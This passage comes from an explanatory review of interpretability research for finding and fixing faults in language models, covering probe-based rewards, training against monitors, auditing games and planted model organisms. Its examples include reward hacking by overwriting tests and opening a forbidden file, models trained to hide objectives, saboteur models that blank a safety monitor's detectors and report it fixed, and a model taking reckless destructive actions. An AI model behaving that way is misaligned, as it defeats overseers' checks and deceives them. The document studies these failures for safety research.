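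Steering initially had the problem Goodfire had predicted for methods that work against gradient descent. The researchers added the refusal direction while the model processed the preferred responses, even though the data were training it to comply. After training, the same direction had less effect on the model's refusals, which suggests the model had learned to counteract it. Adding the direction on the rejected responses worked better. Many of these are refusals, so the steering accounted for them instead of opposing what the data taught.

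The four narrower faults were the hardest to reduce. For each, the researchers reported the best result from any of their methods. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and invented links were still more common than before preference training.

Several things may explain this. Flattery about physics combines a tone with a subject, and Dolci contains few clear examples of flattery on other subjects that could help separate the two. The model also scored high on general flattery tests before preference training. Raising λ brought it back to roughly that level, but raising λ further lowered accuracy without reducing flattery. The model also became somewhat more willing to write the fan fiction even when the researchers deleted matching examples from the preference data. They found many more such stories in the earlier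 fine-tuning data, so other preference pairs may have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

A trait with a clear concept direction was much easier to change. When the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with λ, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion. The method therefore finds context-specific faults better than it corrects them. Goodfire calls correcting such faults a priority and plans to try rewriting the examples responsible for them.

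### From a behaviour back to its examples

A developer who has already noticed a fault can search the training data for its cause. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Xiao and Aranguri, looks for the training pairs behind a known change in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After preference training, the model complied with certain harmful requests when they included an instruction about format. It always refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request included "(no more than 50 words)".

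The method compares two kinds of difference, both measured in the activations of the model before preference training.

1. Collect prompts to which the model refuses before training and complies after it. For each, subtract the average activations on the old answer from those on the new answer. The average over 150 prompts gives a direction for the behaviour.
2. For each training pair, subtract the average activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one.
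3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two differences, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, with similarities of 0.57 to 0.59, the preferred response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. To test whether such pairs caused the behaviour, the researchers changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training.

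| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers (%) | Effect on maths scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63 | no noticeable change |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78 | small drop |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84 | no significant change |

The retraining results are much better evidence than the similarities alone. Swapping worked better than removal, which suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled. Ai2 had several language models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric to choose the preferred one. It probably gave some answers credit for following instructions when the model should have refused. The third change is blunter than the others, since it would remove more than a third of the dataset if the 20 models contributed equally.

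When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the probe was also more effective than using GPT-5-mini to judge how toxic each response was or using gradients to estimate each pair's influence. But both alternatives did better than the probe when they removed the smallest number of pairs.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 leaves out the work of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers started with 8,000 and sampled 100 answers to each from each version of the model, both with and without the extra instruction. GPT-5-mini then scored all of the roughly three million answers. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but ranking with GPT-5-mini didn't need them.

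Xiao and Aranguri also tried the comparison without choosing a behaviour first. They took random user prompts and random training pairs, computed the similarity of every combination, and sorted the results into clusters. Some clusters reflected formatting or longer greetings, and two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. In one of the two, most of the matching training pairs favoured refusal, so the model had learned the opposite of what those pairs were meant to teach. The researchers don't claim that the clusters alone would have revealed the effect of the formatting instruction.

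### Forecasts from average activations

Preference pairs are convenient because each contains a preferred and a rejected response to compare. Ordinary fine-tuning data lacks this contrast, and some faults in the data can't be found by reading it. In subliminal learning, for example, a model acquires a preference from data that seems unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a task called Data2Behavior, which is to predict such effects before training.

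Their method runs the training examples through the untrained model and averages the activations at the last token of each. It then adds this average, h, to the activations a while the same model answers test questions such as "What is your favourite animal?":

a′ = a + α·h

The constant α sets the strength. If the model now names pandas more often, the method predicts that fine-tuning would have the same effect. The method resembles steering with a persona vector, but it doesn't require anyone to write contrasting examples of the trait.

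The researchers tested the method on datasets designed to instil a preference but screened for any mention of it. A keyword search and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in them. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
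| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions were close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, the direction was right but the size was far off, and for New York City the direction was wrong. Training on ordinary data without the planted preference also lowered the figure for New York City, to 0.8%, so most of the fall came from something else. An average of the training data apparently doesn't capture such side effects.

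On Qwen3-14B, the method took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 for fine-tuning. Four examples were enough to predict a rise for Reagan, from 9.4% to 15.6%. However, every example in these datasets carried the planted preference. Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder, and their method doesn't yet identify which examples are responsible.

Choosing α is a more basic difficulty. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In one test of unsafe answers, the true rate after training was 44.85%. The predicted rate was 52.1% with α = 2 and 1.1% with α = 3, where the model's output had broken down. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet has no true rate to compare with, so they would need a rule for choosing α in advance. They also have to choose the test questions, and the method can predict a preference for pandas only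 if one of the questions asks about animals.

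## Can readings of a model's activations serve as a training reward and stay reliable?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text during training, so developers can't inspect that text beforehand. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. So what the model learns depends largely on what the grader rewards.

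A program can grade arithmetic answers, but rewarding a model for avoiding hallucinations takes much more work because someone has to look up every claim. In February 2026, Goodfire presented reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which replaces this checking with probes on a model's activations.

### Training a model to correct its own claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. The model first answered questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the checkable claims, looked them up on the web, and graded sample corrections. The researchers trained four probes on these labels for use in reinforcement learning.

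1. The model answers a question. One probe marks the position of each factual claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If that probability is high, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and the model writes a short passage that does so.
3. A frozen copy of the original model, whose weights never change, reads the passage. A third probe scores the copy's activations if the passage is a retraction, and a fourth if it is a correction. The score estimates the probability that the passage resolves the error.
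4. The original model also rates the passage for legibility and relevance. The reward is the product of these two ratings and the probe's score.
5. Training makes passages with higher rewards more probable.

A correction that scores 0.8 from the probe, 0.9 for legibility and 1 for relevance gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. A garbled correction with the same relevance score, 0.9 from the probe and 0.2 for legibility gets 0.18, so a high probe score can't make up for unreadable text. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the researchers also adjusted the reward during training to keep the ratio near 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

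A model can make errors even when its activations contain information about them. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary for general readers, suggests that earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident claims because checking them was impractical. Confidence would then be a spurious cue that earned rewards whether or not the claims were true. Another possible explanation is that the model can't be sure whether a task calls for facts or fiction.

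Prasad and colleagues have some evidence that a model's activations contain useful information for a training reward. They sampled 256 passages per hallucination from the untrained model and picked the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices resolved the error nearly 15 percentage points more often. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

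### What the 58% consists of

The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when it ran with the probes and used the best of 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes 90 without the probes. Inserting corrections while the model is still writing its answer prevents another 35, partly because later sentences no longer build on the errors. The corrections themselves resolve a net 13, which leaves 42.

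| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10 |
| Untrained model with probes, corrections inserted | about 30 |
| Trained model with probes, corrections kept separate | 31 |
| Trained model with probes, corrections inserted, best of 32 | 58 |

Training contributed more than the first row suggests because it also improved the corrections, but the untrained model got about half the full effect from the probes alone. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, credits the whole 58% to guiding the training, which the paper's breakdown doesn't support.

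At run time the probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. The side effects were small. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6 for the original), so it had not simply become less informative. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was two points, on MMLU. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text break down.

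Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final result, with the same prompts and tools, which weakens the evaluation. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes will probably learn to accept it too, and the evaluation won't count this as an error. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

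Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability tools out of training for the same reason that developers hold back test data. As Neel Nanda (2026) describes their position in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, the tools should only audit finished models, for example by detecting lies, because training against them may not work well and may ruin them for auditing. Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay.

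Several groups, including Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, have found that training against a probe can make the probe less accurate, sometimes without improving the model's behaviour.

Nanda nevertheless defends the research. All training optimises a proxy for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for a model's behaviour but not for its activations. Whether training on activations does harm is an unsettled empirical question. He adds that nobody has yet shown that interpretability works as a final check, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust. This second point is weaker, because developers could spoil a tool by training on it before anyone finds out how well it would have worked as a check.

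One commenter on Nanda's post doesn't object to the research, only to Goodfire selling such methods to the companies that train the most capable models, because the commenter thinks those companies most need a check that isn't used in training. Nanda thought this unlikely to happen soon because adding the methods would complicate delicate training systems, but another commenter estimated that adding them would take a few days of programming.

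### The frozen copy and other replies

Goodfire's main reply to the objection is that the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the model. The copy's weights never change, so the model being trained can earn a higher reward only by writing something different. After training, Prasad and colleagues also ran the probes on the trained model's own activations, and the probes picked good corrections as often as they had with the frozen copy. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run and shows only that the probes still ranked corrections well.

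Fel and colleagues tested the idea harder by making a harmfulness score the entire reward. They computed the score from a concept direction in a frozen copy and trained two models, one that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and one whose refusals had been removed. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both. The original probe's AUC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell only from 0.87 to 0.84 in one model and 0.85 in the other. The probe stayed about as reliable when the scores came from the changing activations of the model being trained, provided the scores were used only as a reward. The frozen copy may therefore matter less than Goodfire first suggested.

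However, a probe can stay accurate and still be a poor reward. The share of harmless prompts that the models answered fell from 98% to 80% in one case and 86% in another. In longer runs, the models produced moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe correctly scored as harmless even though they were not useful answers.

Nanda was more worried about methods that keep refitting the probe during training, because these might produce models that no probe can read. Libon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* by putting the probe's score directly into the loss and updating the probe after each training step. Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness (AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training) and dishonesty (0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before). The share of honest answers under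 pressure rose from 47% to as much as 75%.

In the harmfulness experiments, one model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by explaining that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were empty or garbled. Libon and colleagues point out that a probe for an unwanted property doesn't define a good answer, so a developer has to do that another way, as Prasad and colleagues did with their ratings for legibility and relevance.

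The training method also matters. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that toxicity remained detectable when they used probe scores for preference training, but not for supervised fine-tuning. They could not explain the difference.

### Could a second set of tools serve as the check?

In its essay on splitting gradients into labelled parts, Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Probes and SAEs suit training because a training tool runs millions of times and must use little compute each time. A final test runs once, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as AI agents that investigate a model or networks that answer questions about another network's activations.

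The plan works only if the two sets make different mistakes. Suppose a model would give 1,000 bad answers, and the training tool detects 900 of them. If training removes exactly those, 100 remain. A test tool that also detects 90% of bad answers, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the training tool's, will catch 90 of the 100. If it misses the same answers as the training tool, it will catch none, and the model will appear to have no bad answers left. The test tool's average accuracy before training is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which case applies.

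*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the dispute, distinguishes two ways tools can be related. They can share blind spots from the start, or they can get worse together when training targets one of them. Wong and colleagues found the second pattern in language models used as judges. After a model was trained against one judge on a coding task, that judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training had dropped by 30 to 34%. The other judges were therefore only slightly independent of the first, although stronger judges might have held up better.

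The review argues that probes are easier to keep apart, since developers can train new ones on other data, at other layers, or after the run. Fel and colleagues rank such checks by how much they change from the original probe:

- the same probe, unchanged
- a new linear probe at the same layer
- a new probe at that layer that can also detect nonlinear patterns
- a probe at a different layer
- a separate model that reads only the text

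In most of the experiments, a new linear probe could detect the concept again. But someone has to fit that probe to labelled examples, and if the labels come from the same source as before, the probe inherits their errors. Gemini's double role in the hallucination work is an example. The separate model shares the least with the original probe, but it can't show what the trained model represents internally.

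Goodfire concedes that the tools' independence is limited, because the most successful ones so far all share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. All of them could miss a concept that doesn't fit that assumption. Goodfire is more hopeful about networks that interpret activations more flexibly, but calls its solutions hypothetical until tested. A direct test would be to train against one tool, collect the bad answers that remain, and count how many the other tool detects.

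### When internal rewards did not help

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested SAE features as a reward for Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot. Some features were linked to the phase of the task and, in a small pilot, to success. The model proposed several short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one with the highest SAE reward. This method succeeded in one of four simulated episodes, while the ordinary model succeeded in all four.

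Choosing sequences at random, or by random features, also gave one success in four episodes. The SAE reward therefore didn't help, but there is no evidence that it did harm, and four episodes are very few. The study involved no training, so training on the reward can't have caused it to fail. The reward was probably a poor measure of success to begin with. Features that are more active in successful episodes may only reflect how far the robot has got. Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their reward probes to graded examples of the outcome they wanted.

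Wong and colleagues offer a closer comparison, since they also tried to reduce hallucination. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to write short biographies and rewarded it for the number of facts as well as their accuracy. The model learned to prioritize adding facts over accuracy. A penalty from a probe on the model's activations had no effect at first, and an improved version reduced hallucination by only 9%. A language-model judge, improved in similar ways, reduced it by 86%.

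The probe had caught 68% of the hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those in the biographies. Coverage can't fully explain the difference from RLFR, because RLFR's probes also missed 44% at run time. The rewards differed too. In the biographies, every extra fact earned some reward, so the penalty had to outweigh a reward for the behaviour it was supposed to discourage. In RLFR, a model that didn't know the right answer could still earn a good reward by retracting the claim. The July review also attributes RLFR's success to how easily the model could find an honest option.

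In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and the model could cheat by overwriting the tests. The combined incentives can be calculated for a hypothetical monitor that is right 90% of the time, makes its mistakes at random and subtracts 3 points whenever it reports cheating.

cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 · 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.25

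The 0.35 is the share of problems the model could solve honestly at that stage. Honest attempts therefore have a higher expected reward than cheating, and simulated monitors of this kind suppressed most of the cheating. Real probes and judges with similar accuracy did worse because their mistakes follow patterns. Easier problems also reduced cheating, since they raise the expected reward of an honest attempt. When the model could solve about half the problems at the start, 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the hard set.

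Rewards based on activations also require the fault to show up in individual answers. Olmo 3 becomes more sycophantic during preference training, even though a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. When Fel and colleagues corrected the reward for sycophancy in each answer, they lost about as much of the benefit of training as gentler training would have lost. Penalising the sycophancy direction's influence on the model's preferences worked much better, keeping sycophancy near its original level and preserving most of the benchmark gains.

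Fel and colleagues got their best result with an internal reward in a game where the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact value was in a file that the model was told not to open. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98% of the games without it. On chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, which were not part of the training, it opened the file in at most 0.4% of cases, compared with 30% for the original model.

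But the game had a second shortcut, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. The researchers counted every solution that didn't use the file as honest, including any that relied on this pattern. The probe detected only the forbidden file, so the penalty gave the model no reason to avoid the second shortcut.

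## How well do the tools find faults that nobody has described?

A developer looking for unknown faults needs to know how often a tool would catch something like the second shortcut in the number game. Ordinary models are a poor test of this, because when a search finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the search failed. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model, keep it secret from whoever is searching, and count how often the search succeeds. They call such a model a model organism.

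### From human teams to automated auditors

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues turned this idea into a contest called an auditing game. They trained a language model to write whatever reward models score highly and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

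Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can play only once because it then knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaces the human teams with an AI agent. The agent found the same objective in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick with an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to these successes. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

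Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that display it or with invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker method used only examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

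The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
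| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Many answers whose first words are already written | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools all rely on the model's outputs rather than its internals. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of inputs, and the agent reads the model's responses. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

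Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easiest targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same training. On models that received the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

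SAEs helped little overall, but they were useful in some cases. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty was misleading, since they often confessed to faults they didn't have.

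The agent is therefore responsible for some of the shortfall. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might learn more from the same evidence. But the people who saw heat maps that highlighted the background also often failed to conclude that anything was wrong, so a better agent may not remove the problem entirely.

### One quirk, seven ways to plant it

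The models in AuditBench differ in how strongly they show their behaviours as well as in how they learned them, so it is hard to say which of the two makes a fault easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the two. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about 1 billion weights each, Ai2's OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 3:

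- eight false beliefs about baking cakes, for example that the oven should be at 450°F
- a preference for Italian dishes when the subject is food
- a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military

Six of the seven training methods fine-tune a finished model on preference pairs, conversations or documents, with each kind of data used either alone or mixed half and half with unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, repeats the preference training from OLMo 2's original recipe, but with the quirk in less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs. This is much closer to how a developer would introduce a fault by accident, as happened with the fan fiction in Dolci. The researchers trained 61 models, including repeats with reordered or regenerated data.

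The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the main OLMo 2 models, submarines came up in 75 to 81% of answers on military subjects, false baking facts in 23 to 31% of answers about cakes, and the Italian preference in 9 to 15% of answers about food. The quirks almost never appeared in answers on unrelated subjects.

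They also passed the quirks on by distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the answers of another (the teacher). For each quirk and base model, the eight teachers were the seven trained models and one that was only instructed to show the quirk. Each teacher had two students, one of which trained on answers mixed with unrelated data, for a total of 3 × 2 × 8 × 2 = 96 students. The student always had a different base model from its teacher, to avoid subliminal learning.

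Four detection methods were then used to look for the quirk. In the main tests, each started from the difference in activations between the model with the quirk and the model it was trained from.

- An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, describes the difference in words. A second language model reads the descriptions and guesses the quirk.
- In steering, the researchers add the average difference to the activations while the model writes. A language model compares the results with ordinary answers and guesses the quirk.
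- The logit lens converts the difference into the words it would make more likely. A judge that knows the quirk picks out the relevant ones.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, with a correction for the way a network's representations change from layer to layer.

The table gives the average share of correct identifications with activation oracles.

| Models | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1 |
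| Integrated preference training only | 10.8 |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3 |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on conversations | 28.9 |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on documents | 21.7 |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0 |
| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8 |

Integrated training also ranked last or second to last when the tool was steering, for nearly every quirk and base model. The logit lens results for Italian food were an exception, but those for submarines showed the largest gap of all. At the last layer of OLMo 2, words related to the submarine quirk had 69% of the probability in the model fine-tuned only on conversations and 3% in the model with integrated training, although the second model mentioned submarines slightly more often.

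Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models may be easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student model learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it picks up the quirk without the style. With integrated training, the quirk is probably also harder to find because the difference between the models before and after that stage contains everything the preference data taught, and the quirk is a small part of it. The test is still fair, because a developer who compares a model before and after a real training stage has the same difficulty.

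No simple rule predicts which models will be hard to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder for the oracle to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Regenerating the submarine data with a language model made the quirk harder to find, although the models showed it just as often. The ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Reordering the data changed little, which suggests that these differences aren't just noise, but the researchers only had the resources to check this for the cake quirk.

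The comparison with an earlier model also matters. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the submarine model alone, the 69% fell to about 0.001%.

SAEs did so poorly that the researchers left them out of the main results. To measure how many features look relevant by chance, they used the judge for one quirk to rate models with a different quirk. On general prompts, the share of relevant features exceeded this chance level in only one of twelve Gemma models, and only slightly (6.2% against 5.7%). On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models they tested exceeded it, but choosing such prompts requires knowing the quirk's general subject. The test is weak evidence about SAEs in general because it used one ready-made SAE with about 16,000 features, a small fraction of the 2.1 million in the dictionary that revealed the "toxic persona".

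### What this does to earlier success rates

A tool's success rate on a planted fault depends on both the tool and how the fault was planted. The three teams' wins and the agent's 42% all come from one model with one training history, and nobody knows how either result would have changed if Marks and colleagues had planted the objective differently. Szablewski and colleagues advise researchers to test each tool on models made in many ways, to match and report how strongly the models show the fault, and not to draw strong conclusions from any single model.

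Most planted faults come from narrow fine-tuning, so the published rates are probably closer to a best case than to what a developer should expect. The goblin fault, planted through about 5% of the preference data, was a more realistic target than most. But 1-billion-weight models that favor submarines are also very different from a frontier model with a dangerous fault, and a larger model might represent its quirks more clearly. AuditBench also found, in 70-billion-weight models, that the training method can determine whether a tool helps.

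### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

If planted faults are an unreliable test, researchers need another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for three scientific standards. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them includes holding on inputs unlike the training data. And it should predict failures before anyone has seen them. They rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. SAEs get "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility. Concept bottlenecks are falsifiable but don't predict failures.

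Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. It could represent "doctor", in which case the model has a bias, or "male", in which case it doesn't. Every training example fits both readings, so the researcher can tell which is right only by testing new inputs, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

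This is a large part of why spurious correlations are hard to detect by examining a model's internals. In the two-cue X-ray model, an activation that is high for every sick patient could stand for the lungs or the marker, and we can't tell which from the training images. A person's label for an SAE feature has the same weakness, because it is based on examples in which the two cues may always occur together. Lee and colleagues add that SAEs often fail on data unlike their own training data, and that the usual training objective of low average loss rewards a model for using any cue that works. More varied data may not help if the data don't record the true cause of a pattern.

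In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on faults that nobody had planted and judged the tools by their predictions. Their automated pipeline collects a model's answers to real users' prompts, and a language model picks out surprising behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Gemma 3 explained a program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs to `a` and `b`, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 answers. The assumption that names describe what code does is an ordinary one, because they usually do.

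Another model (Claude Opus 4.8) read the original conversation and predicted whether an edit would change the tested model's behaviour. It made predictions with and without tools that read the tested model's activations: activation oracles, SAEs, and a network that describes activations in plain language. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

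The tools changed individual predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For the network that writes descriptions, a judge found such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tools do well on planted faults. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word, and an auditor only has to notice it. A natural fault, by contrast, often depends on something visible in the prompt.

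The experiment limited the tools to reading activations, because editing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. The findings are therefore not evidence against methods that change activations, such as SHIFT or steering.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas that other methods can check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases of this kind. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool helped trace this to fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In all four, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. That is a fair criticism of those four cases, but in each one someone had already noticed the behaviour. If a fault has not yet caused a visible error, a language model has no description to guess from.

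### Training against many cues at once

A developer could also try to make a model less prone to shortcuts in general, without finding out which ones it uses. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with models that answer questions about images.

The researchers started from 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers selected the errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each error, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, and kept the case if at least one of three models was 30 percentage points less accurate when the cue was present. This left 124 different spurious correlations. None of 15 models did better than guessing on the original images, partly because the questions were chosen for being misleading.

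The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.2 (11 billion weights) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with Llama first.

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen correlations, original images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 / 35.2 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 79.8 |
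| Original misleading images | 59.2 / 45.6 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2 / 64.8 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

The generated images roughly doubled accuracy on correlations the models had never trained on, a far larger effect on unknown faults than any tool in AuditBench achieved on hidden behaviours. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points, and mixing in ordinary questions recovered only about half of that.

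Yang and colleagues conclude that the models may need their shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. Another possibility is that the models learned to avoid whatever answer the most obvious cue suggests, because that answer is wrong in every misleading image. This habit would also carry over to unseen correlations, and it would cause errors wherever the obvious answer is right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated images without the cue would help to separate the two explanations.

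The method also depends on visible errors. The researchers found their 124 correlations because GPT-4o gave wrong answers to questions with known answers. If a hospital's marker agreed with the diagnosis in every available image, it would not have been collected, though training on many other cues might still have weakened the model's reliance on it.

### What Anthropic reports about its own models

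Anthropic's 2026 documents describe searches for faults in models it is about to release. In January, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the company's usual audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem as fixed.

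An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher who didn't know which was which studied the results for up to two hours and identified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had usually marked the incriminating conversations as suspicious, but the averages hid them because even the harmless models behaved erratically. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit still needs a person to read the worst conversations. They acknowledge that the test covers an easy case. The audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, not their activations.

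Anthropic uses interpretability tools in other parts of its assessments. It reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, while it acts, that it is crossing a line. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, note that in its system cards (the reports it publishes with its models), the company mostly applies such tools to questions that no other method can check, such as whether a model suspects a test without saying so. Anthropic usually hedges these findings for that reason.

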